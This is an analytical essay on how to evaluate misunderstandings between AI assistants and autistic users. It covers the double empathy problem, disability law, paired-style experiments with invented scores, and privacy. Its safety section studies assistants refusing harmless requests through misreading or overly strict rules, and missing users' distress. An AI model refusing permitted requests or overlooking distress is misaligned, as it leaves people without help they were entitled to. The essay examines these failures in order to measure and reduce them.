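A model has no neurotype, and it doesn't clearly meet Milton's definition, which concerns "social actors" and their perceptions of the lifeworld. He called the problem double because both people experience it. When an assistant misreads a question such as "Why?", only the user is puzzled or worn out, as far as anyone can tell. So "empathy" is a poor word for what might carry over. The mismatch effect is a better candidate because researchers can calculate it from scores without assuming anything about either party's mind.

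Another difference is that a model can change its style on request, apparently without strain, whereas autistic people often find masking exhausting. But the change can be shallow. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, models given only a profile of the user added about 1.6 headings per reply but hardly changed how much they encouraged masking. To change more than the format, users had to spell out what they wanted, which is difficult for someone who thinks a question like "Why?" was already clear.

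An assistant's default behavior also affects everyone who uses the product, whereas a supervisor who snaps at questions affects only a small team. The provider can look for patterns across many conversations, while each user sees only their own. But a supervisor and an employee may learn each other's ways over the years, and an assistant that keeps no memory of its users has to start again in each conversation.

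### An example to count

Suppose an autistic user asks an assistant how to organise a spreadsheet of bills, and it recommends one row per payment. The user likes the idea and types "Why?" to learn the reason for it. The assistant apologises and recommends one column per month. The user types "Why did you change it?" The assistant apologises again and offers a third layout, and the user gives up.

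Suppose also that an evaluator asks the user what they meant and pairs both the user and the assistant with other partners. A different assistant gives this user the reason straight away, and the original assistant does well with people who write "That sounds good, but what's the advantage?" On this evidence the failure is two-sided, but how to count it is still an open question.

### Charging the model alone

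Most current evaluations would count the conversation as a failure by the assistant and ignore the user's part in it. This makes practical sense, because the provider can change its product, but an evaluator can't change the users and shouldn't try.

Disability law gives the approach some further support, because it can require service providers to adjust what they do. How much it requires depends heavily on the country.

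The clearest duty is in the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Scotland and Wales. The *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), explains that anyone who serves the public, whether for money or not, must take reasonable steps to avoid putting disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, where "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The final code took effect on 5 August 2026 and made no new law, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force*, and DWF's *EHRC Code of Practice for service providers* (2026) reports that its text is the same as the draft's. The law firm SHMA notes that the duty applies equally to digital and online services.

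Providers have to anticipate likely barriers whether or not they know that a particular customer is disabled, so an autistic user shouldn't have to disclose a diagnosis to benefit from the duty. Providers don't have to foresee every individual's needs, but a further step may become reasonable once somebody has pointed out a difficulty. The EHRC gives the example of a man who needs Braille but keeps receiving printed letters because the organisation's software can't store his preference. The organisation sends Braille whenever he phones to ask, but it may still be breaking the law. The situation seems rather similar when an assistant makes a user explain in every new conversation that "Why?" is only a question.

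Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on its cost, the provider's resources and whether it would work. Providers don't have to change the fundamental nature of their service, but they can't charge disabled people for adjustments. Once a claimant has shown a substantial disadvantage and named a possible adjustment, the provider has to prove that making it would be unreasonable. A large AI company would have trouble proving that it was unreasonable to add a sentence of explanation.

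A claim over the spreadsheet could still fail. A court might consider two wasted turns trivial, and many neurodivergent people may not meet the Act's definition of disability, which requires an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. Courts assess that effect by what a person cannot do. Autistic claimants may therefore have to describe themselves in the deficit account's terms to win a remedy that requires the provider to adapt.

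In the United States, Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires places of public accommodation to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, as The Regulatory Review's *Federal Courts Disagree Over Accessibility Online* explains. An AI assistant has no physical premises, and judges disagree about whether a business without premises counts as a "place". Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that three federal appeals courts have limited Title III to physical structures, while two have held that it could apply more broadly. Crowell & Moring's *What Is a "Place"?* (2024) describes a New York ruling that Title III doesn't cover the website of an online-only business. Nakata's *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (2026) reports that the outcome of such cases still depended on where people filed them.

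State and local governments have a clearer duty under Title II of the same law. They must make their websites and apps meet the WCAG 2.1 technical standard at level AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives larger governments until April 2027 and smaller ones until April 2028. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats a similar rule for private businesses as only a future possibility. The standard mostly covers features like captions, contrast and keyboard controls, so a chatbot could meet it and still misread users' questions.

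The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, but only to listed products and services, according to e-include's *The European Accessibility Act*. Taylor Wessing's *Impact of the European Accessibility Act on e-commerce* includes computers, phones, banking, e-books and e-commerce among the categories, but not AI assistants as such. A chatbot in a bank's app might count as part of the banking service, and an assistant sold by subscription might count as e-commerce, though perhaps only for its sign-up and payment pages. The law is therefore a fairly good reason to hold the provider responsible in Britain, and a much weaker one in the US and the EU.

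Holding only the model responsible for misunderstandings treats users as passive. Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, studied discussions in 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit and found people sharing workarounds for the problems they met. Some users write their neurotype and preferences into standing instructions. An evaluation that records only what the assistant did leaves out this skill. Park and colleagues also warn that expecting only non-autistic people to accommodate is as much of a problem as expecting only autistic people to do so, because it portrays autistic people as dependent.

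Making a provider responsible for fixing misunderstandings doesn't imply that its users are helpless, any more than a ramp implies that wheelchair users are. Users' workarounds even strengthen the case for making the provider responsible, since thousands of people are each doing work that it could do once. But the developer also needs to know why a misunderstanding happened. A developer who knows only that the assistant failed might train it never to treat "Why?" as an objection, and it would then misread everyone who means it as one.

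### Counting a two-sided failure

An evaluator could instead mark the conversation as a two-sided failure, reasoning that blaming either party would hide the cause. The user's question was clear by their own standards and the other assistant's, and the original assistant has a habit that works with most people. A developer who knows this will look for a reply that suits both kinds of user rather than conclude that the assistant is generally bad at explaining itself.

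The label may also affect how people think about autistic users. In the small trial by Tang and colleagues, coaching made neurotypical people less inclined to blame communication difficulties on deficits in autistic people. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a simulation with a similar aim, designed with an autistic advisory board and tested with 12 people. It shows neurotypical people how one statement can have several interpretations, so that they consider their own part in a misunderstanding.

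Companies could use the label "two-sided" as an excuse. A company could report that a third of its failures with autistic users were two-sided, then make no one responsible for fixing them, or argue that each should count as only half a failure. The parties are also far from equal, since the company wrote the software that the user is relying on for a task such as sorting out bills. Grand Valley State University's *Revealing the Double Empathy Problem* points out that misunderstanding between people may run in both directions while the stigma falls disproportionately on autistic people. Dividing the blame evenly between an assistant and its user could hide the same imbalance.

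Defenders of the label can reply that it describes a cause, and that a shared cause doesn't have to mean equal responsibility. Moore (2026) gives an example in *How Neuronormative Expectations Turn Relational Difficulties into Individual Failures*. Carl, who is neurotypical, invites Paul, who is autistic, for a drink after a long conference. Paul says, "No, I need to go home." Carl takes this as a rejection. Paul explains that he does want to spend time with Carl but needs to be alone after a day around people, and Carl tells him he doesn't need to make excuses. Paul pauses to think, and Carl takes the pause as proof that he was right. Moore says the two men produced this outcome together, but that it is "primarily attributable to Carl".

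Moore's judgement makes better sense as one about responsibility than as an attempt to divide the effect of a combination between two partners, which nobody can do. Paul offered a correction and Carl turned it down. When the user asked why the assistant had changed the layout, the question showed that the first layout had been fine. The assistant, much like Carl, turned that correction down.

So the excuse fails logically, but it might still work in practice, because the label "two-sided" doesn't include a judgement like Moore's unless someone adds one.

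### Recording the breakdown and assigning the repair

Another option is to keep two records. The first describes the misunderstanding as a fact about the pair, covering what the user meant, how the assistant interpreted it, how well each communicates with other partners, and what problems it caused. The second identifies who should prevent it next time.

In the spreadsheet example, the first record would say that the user wrote only "Why?", that the assistant tends to treat questions as complaints, and that the user lost two turns and then gave up. The second record would name the provider as the one who should make a change, because adding a sentence that gives the reason would help this user and do little harm to anyone else. The user could also choose to write "Why? I'm just curious", but the evaluator wouldn't require it.

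People already choose remedies without first agreeing on causes. Moore discusses a 1999 study by Nind of three autistic people with intellectual disabilities, Kris, Ben and Gary, whom others had described as withdrawn or uninterested in people. Their interaction partners then began to follow their lead and to treat whatever they did as a contribution to the interaction. Kris started to approach people, Ben to share activities with school staff, and Gary to seek out his parents and show them affection. Nind wrote of impairments in social communication, whereas Moore thinks the withdrawal came from the interaction. Three case studies aren't enough to show which explanation is correct, but on either view the partners were right to change.

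British disability law fits this option better than it fits blaming the model alone. A court applying the duty to make reasonable adjustments has to decide whether a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage and whether a reasonable step would help. It doesn't have to find that the provider caused the misunderstanding.

The provider will often be the one to fix a misunderstanding, because one change to the product saves effort for everyone who uses it. A critic could say that this approach therefore still blames the model, since the fix will nearly always fall to the provider. But sometimes the user or someone else has to act. If the user never mentions that a spreadsheet is for a tax return, the assistant can ask what it is for, but only the user can answer. If an employer has told the assistant to keep its replies to one line, the employer should change that instruction.

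The more serious objection is that people will ignore the second record. Public rankings usually show one number, and developers work to improve that number. An evaluator who publishes a careful description of each pair, with the repairs in an appendix, may have less influence than one who deducts a point. Evaluators could address this by publishing the number of breakdowns attributed to the provider as prominently as the main score, but they would have to agree to do so, and companies that test their own products have little reason to volunteer.

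Who assigns responsibility for the repair also matters, because a developer could keep deciding that the user should have been clearer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing the rule before they see the conversations and by having autistic people help write it. A sensible rule would assign the repair to whoever can prevent the breakdown with the least total effort, counting the effort of every user who would otherwise have to explain themselves.

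Even then, a change that helps one user may hinder another. Giving a reason with every suggestion would suit the person with the bills but might irritate someone with ADHD who finds long replies hard to read. The EHRC gives a similar example, in which a rule against dogs keeps out blind people who use guide dogs but doesn't affect those who use only white canes. A service has to consider the different needs of both groups. For an assistant, that may mean leaving the default unchanged and remembering what each user has asked for.

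## How an evaluation could measure both sides

To describe a misunderstanding as something that arises between the user and the assistant, an evaluator needs to know what the user meant and what the user took the reply to mean. Tests of AI assistants rarely record either, and none seems to record both while also comparing users of different neurotypes. An evaluator would have to build such a test from existing methods. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately but have not yet combined them.

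The closest precedent is a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a patient and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when given the scenarios directly, but in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations in which participants described the scenarios in their own words. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of these participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a lower rate than among people who did not use a model.

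Information therefore went missing in both directions. The loss from user to model is fairly easy to explain, because the user's opening message left out necessary details in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. The loss from model to user is harder to explain. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of them were relevant, so a participant could have understood the reply perfectly and still picked the wrong condition. To tell a misunderstanding from a bad choice, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they thought the reply said. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less information, but the same comparison of stages would work with any model.

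### Recording what each side meant

The user who likes the idea of one row per payment types "Why?" and presses send. Before the reply appears, a box opens where they can explain what they meant, and they write, "I like it. What's the advantage?" The assistant never sees this note. Users write it at this point because writing it before sending might lead them to phrase the message more clearly, and reading the reply first might change their memory of what they meant. The box could appear after a random third of messages, since answering it every time would be tiring.

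Raters can't rely on the transcript alone to work out what a user meant. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions they had expressed. Other people and language models then guessed those emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and wrong guesses, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and less similar annotators scored 0.28. Language models did better, at 0.40, but still poorly. The study did not look at neurotype.

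A user who finds it hard to describe what they meant could choose from a list of categories. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) sorts indirect messages into those that seek information, seek guidance, or express a feeling or judgement. The user's "Why?" was seeking information, but the assistant read it as expressing a feeling or judgement. However, the paper compares models' interpretations with other people's. By that standard, the assistant would be right whenever most people would have misread the user in the same way.

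To measure the assistant's side, the evaluator copies the conversation up to that point and asks the model what the user meant. The user shouldn't see the answer, because it could change the rest of the conversation. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?*, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions from the assistant before reviewing its plans. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the plans, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52 per cent of the faulty ones, compared with 39 per cent. Seeing the assistant restate their request could affect users in a similar way.

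The interpretation a model states may not be the one that shaped its reply. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) offers a partial check by separating the variation in a model's replies into parts due to the user's intent, the wording, and chance. An evaluator could replace "Why?" with "What's the advantage?" and run the conversation again. If the model then gives a reason instead of apologizing, it was responding to the wording, regardless of the interpretation it stated.

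For the return direction, the copied model states the main point of its reply, and the user says what the reply told them and what they would do next. The spreadsheet conversation might produce these records:

| Direction | What the sender meant | What the receiver understood | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | I like this layout and want to know its advantage | The user dislikes the layout | 0 |
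| Assistant to user | Here is another layout you may prefer | The first layout had a mistake in it | 0 |

Independent raters, some of them neurodivergent, score how well the two statements in each pair match as 0, 1 or 2, the scale used in the Belgian study of guessing strangers' thoughts. Raters need only the two statements, so the evaluator can hide the user's neurotype and the rest of the conversation from them.

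An evaluation should ask users what a reply said, even if it also asks whether the reply was clear. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) tested 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 without. Participants read German texts that were in their original form, simplified by an expert or simplified by a machine. Among the readers with intellectual disabilities, multiple-choice questions were the best way to detect which versions were easier to understand, and difficulty ratings were the worst. These readers rated the machine-simplified texts as slightly easier than the originals, although their answers showed only a modest benefit. Multiple-choice questions could also let users who have trouble restating a reply show that they understood it.

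The evaluator also counts the turns and words used for repair. In the spreadsheet conversation, these include "Why did you change it?" and the second apology. A low count doesn't always mean there were few misunderstandings, because users may ignore mistakes by an assistant that they would correct in a person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants started repairs less often when they communicated by text, and even less often when they knew that software had produced the words. The private records would show misunderstandings that users didn't try to repair.

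The evaluator should count attempted repairs as well as successful ones, because some attempts fail. In an exchange shown in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a model identifies the source of the trouble, gives another wrong answer and corrects itself only when the user tries again. The evaluator should also note when the first mismatch occurred, because *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* found that early failures of this kind predict later breakdowns. Tang and colleagues treated fewer turns as a sign of efficiency, but a conversation can also be short because the user gave up.

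The last two measures are task success and comfort. The comfort questions should cover enjoyment and effort separately, because a user can get the right spreadsheet and still be worn out by getting it.

### Why one model is not enough

Suppose an evaluator runs this test with one assistant, and raters find a good match for 80 per cent of non-autistic users' messages and 60 per cent of autistic users' messages. By the same arithmetic as for human pairs,

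gap = difference between the two groups of users + difference in how well each group suits this assistant

The 20-point gap alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the users and how much from their match with this assistant. Autistic users might be 20 points harder for any assistant to understand, or they might be as clear as anyone else but a poor match for this one. Testing ten thousand more users would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the two effects.

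Adding a second communication style solves this. The difference between the groups of users is the same for both styles, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one style's gap from the other's. Both styles should run on the same underlying model so that they have the same knowledge. An "inferring" style might take a short question in its most common sense, soften its suggestions and leave out reasons that seem obvious. An "explicit" style might take the wording at face value and give a reason with each suggestion. *NeuroBridge* did something similar by configuring an AI character to be direct and literal. Specifying habits like these is safer than asking a model for an "autistic" style, because that request produces little that is distinctive and many autistic people might prefer the inferring style.

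Here are invented scores for the two styles:

| Users | Inferring style | Explicit style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Non-autistic | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 75 |

The group gap is 81 − 69 = 12 points, and the style effect is 80 − 70 = 10 points in favour of the explicit style. The interaction is the group gap under the other style minus the gap under the explicit style, (80 − 60) − (82 − 78) = 16 points. If we treat the explicit style as the match for autistic users, the mismatch effect, as calculated for human pairs, is half the interaction, or 8 points.

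An evaluator would have reported a 20-point problem with autistic users after testing only the inferring style, but a 4-point problem after testing only the explicit style. The next table shows four results that look identical until the evaluator tests the second style. Each pair of scores lists autistic users first.

| Pattern | Inferring style | Explicit style | Group gap | Style effect | Interaction |
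|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group difference | 60, 80 | 60, 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak style | 60, 80 | 75, 95 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Partial mismatch | 60, 80 | 78, 82 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Reversal | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the result is a group difference, switching between these styles would not help. The developer should look for something else that makes autistic users' messages hard to interpret, or try a third style in case these two share the feature that causes the problem. If the result is a weak style, the developer should adopt the explicit style for all users, although the gap will remain.

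If the mismatch is partial, the explicit style is also the better default for everyone, because it helps autistic users a great deal and does not disadvantage the others. This result would leave some doubt about the cause, because the inferring style may just be vague and non-autistic users may be better at guessing what it means. A reversal, in which each style works well for one group and badly for the other, is much harder to explain that way. Neither style would then be a good default for everyone, and the assistant would have to adapt to the person or ask.

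Scores near the maximum can create a false interaction. In the study by Säuberli and colleagues, readers without intellectual disabilities answered 92.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and 25 of the 48 questions received only correct answers from that group. A better text could hardly have raised their scores. If an evaluation used tasks this easy, the explicit style would appear to help only autistic users. The evaluator should also calculate the table separately for each direction, because an assistant using a given style can interpret users well but explain itself badly.

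### Disclosure and privacy

An assistant might close the gap by itself if it knew that the user was autistic. To test this, an evaluator could have autistic users hold some conversations in which the assistant's instructions mention their autism and some in which they don't. Users would agree to both in advance but wouldn't be told which was which. In everyday use, they would know the assistant had this information because they would have typed it themselves, so a further condition could let them disclose their autism in their own words.

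Better matches would not show whether disclosure is good for the user. One participant interviewed by Wohn and colleagues noticed that the example replies praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. An assistant could perfectly understand a question from a user who has disclosed their autism and still advise them to blend in. The evaluator should therefore report the quality of the advice separately from the match scores.

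The private notes also create a risk because they link a person's diagnosis to what they were really thinking about their bills, boss or health. Bean and colleagues collected their data under pseudonyms and separated the pseudonyms from the data before publishing it. Five participants in the German reading study refused to let the researchers publish their anonymised raw data, so the researchers left it out of the public files but still used it in the analysis. Evaluators could take the same precautions, keep the diagnoses in a separate file and let users delete any note. The assistant's provider shouldn't receive the notes.

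### Whether a score means the same in both groups

Comparing the groups' comfort ratings assumes that the questions work equally well for autistic and non-autistic people. Test designers call this measurement invariance. In a simple form, a person's answer to a question is

answer = starting point + weight × actual comfort + chance

Designers check for invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal weights, scalar invariance adds equal starting points, and strict invariance adds equal amounts of chance variation.

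Comparing the two groups' average comfort requires scalar invariance. Testing the interaction requires only that the question have the same weight in both groups, because a constant difference in how generously the groups rate cancels out when the evaluator compares the two styles. Suppose the explicit style really raises everyone's comfort by 3 points, but the question has a weight of 1 for non-autistic users and 0.5 for autistic users. The ratings will then rise by 3 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second, and the evaluator will find an interaction that does not exist.

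This is a practical worry with existing questionnaires. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Anxiety Scale for Autism–Adults* found the same overall structure in autistic and non-autistic adults but unequal weights. *Measurement invariance of the parent-reported Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in autistic adolescents* found that 18 of 25 questions worked differently for autistic and non-autistic 17-year-olds, including one about being considerate of other people's feelings. *Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)* reports that its 25-question masking scale does meet the strict standard for autistic and non-autistic men and women, so evaluators could use it to check whether masking explains a result.

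Outward signs of comfort, such as nods, were a poor guide to rapport in the original Edinburgh chains, so counting them does not avoid the problem. Raters may also give a long, fluent restatement a higher match score than a terse one with the same content. An evaluator can test for this by including pairs of restatements that differ only in length.

### How many people, and which ones

Interactions take large samples to measure. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, with equal numbers in each cell, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect such as the group gap. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4², or 16, times the sample.

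The number depends heavily on the pattern, though. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes interactions in which an effect reverses, disappears or merely shrinks. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the approximate formula is

people per cell = (2.8 × 2 × standard deviation ÷ interaction)²

If users' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the partial mismatch of 16 points requires 77 people in each of the four cells, or about 310 in total. Detecting an interaction of 8 points requires about 1,200 people in total, while detecting the 40-point reversal requires about 50.

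The evaluation needs fewer participants if everyone tries both styles. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.6, detecting the 16-point interaction takes about 62 people, and detecting the 8-point one takes about 250. Half of each group should start with each style, because users may carry habits from the first conversation into the second. The evaluator must also count people, not messages, as independent observations, since fifty messages from one terse user provide little information about other users.

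The autistic users' score of 60 with the inferring style is an average, so it could mean that the assistant serves all of them moderately well, or that it serves half of them very well and the other half very badly. The evaluator should publish the spread of scores and test whether habits such as typing short questions predict problems better than a diagnosis does. Users with ADHD or dyslexia would need their own comparisons.

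Most autistic volunteers for a typing test will be fluent writers, but *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that a substantial proportion of autistic adults do not develop fluent language. Säuberli and colleagues show that broader recruitment is possible, since autism was among the most common diagnoses in their group with intellectual disabilities. They improved their reading app after three people from the same educational programme tried it, and limited sessions to five people so that staff could help.

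### Tracing a safety failure to a misreading

An assistant can refuse a harmless request because it misread the request, or because its rules are too strict. It can also miss someone's distress, or notice it and respond badly. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to misread a simulated teenager's suicidal wish to escape, describing it as a "desire for peace" and suggesting distractions, with no referral. *DistressBench* (2026), which tested 25 models on conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, found that even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out a necessary action, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3 per cent of conversations.

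The private records would let the evaluator separate these causes. Suppose autistic adults supply 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the blunt question about a painkiller's lethal dose, and 100 messages based on times when they were in distress. The evaluation should not recruit people in a current crisis. After each failure, the evaluator adds the writer's recorded meaning to the conversation and reruns it.

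| Invented results | Harmless requests | Messages about distress |
|---|---|---|
| Failures out of 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Failures in which the assistant misread the writer | 14 | 12 |
| Failures that disappeared once the assistant knew the meaning | 10 | 9 |

The ordinary safety score is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. With the meaning supplied, it rises to 169, or 84.5 per cent, so misreading accounts for 9.5 points of the loss. The published score should stay at 75, because people whose distress the assistant misread still went without help. The second score shows the developer that 19 failures require better interpretation, while the other 31 require a change in how the assistant responds. If misreading accounted for only 2 points among non-autistic users, the evaluator would have a reason to compare communication styles.

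Refusals are hard to fix because someone with bad intentions can also write that they only want to stay safe. The assistant can't believe every such statement, so some refusals that wrong an honest user may be reasonable given the evidence it had.

In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which used simulated adolescents, giving models instructions about teenagers' needs cut their overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent, but they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time. Evaluators can't easily use a standard questionnaire to decide which writers were at risk. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire* found that a scale based on a leading theory of suicide works differently in autistic adults, perhaps because it treats experiences that are common in their lives, such as isolation, as rare warning signs. *Development and validation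 of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire* describes a suicide-risk questionnaire adapted for autistic adults, but its structure differed in non-autistic people, so total scores may not be comparable between the groups.

DistressBench's experts disagreed about whether a reply must name the user's distress or may show recognition indirectly. Asking the user to restate the reply would help settle this case by case, because indirect recognition is of little use to someone who didn't notice it.

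### Who designs and scores the test

Disabled people have already helped to build evaluations of language models. The most developed example is *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026). Its team held five workshops at Microsoft with over 100 disabled people, recruited through an employee network. Disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they did not recognise as meaningful. The team wrote 175 prompts, collected replies from three models, and had people with experience of disability judge all 525 replies.

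This produced findings that a standard safety test would have missed. About one in seven ordinary, well-meant questions got a harmful reply, such as a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors for a user afraid to leave the house. Two automatic classifiers flagged only 1 and 2 per cent of the replies that the annotators considered harmful. But the study judged harm in single replies, so it can't show whether the models understood anyone. It also drew on a network of employees, which leaves out disabled people without jobs.

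The annotators also disagreed about 27 per cent of the replies. On pity, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kim and colleagues plausibly attribute this to real differences within the disabled community. They then let one person, who had expertise in testing models but no experience of disability, settle every dispute. This is an odd choice for a project based on lived experience, and they acknowledge that this person flagged fewer of the subtle harms. They will not release the individual judgements, to protect the annotators' privacy.

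Autistic raters also disagree with each other. The two autistic readers in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* gave different answers on 52 of 100 randomly chosen sentences, then discussed the hardest cases and wrote down their reasons. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes an autistic researcher's study of six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, who labelled similar material in four rounds and then joined a design session about the obstacles they had met. A similar pilot would help before raters score any matches.

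Another option is to keep the groups' judgements separate. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) built one test set from annotators with high scores for autistic traits and another from those with low scores, which prevents the majority from outvoting the minority. But it kept only the sentences on which each group agreed perfectly, so it lost the contested cases. When raters disagree in a two-direction test, they can show the user the assistant's interpretation after the conversation and ask whether that was what they meant, which is better than relying on a vote or an outside judge.
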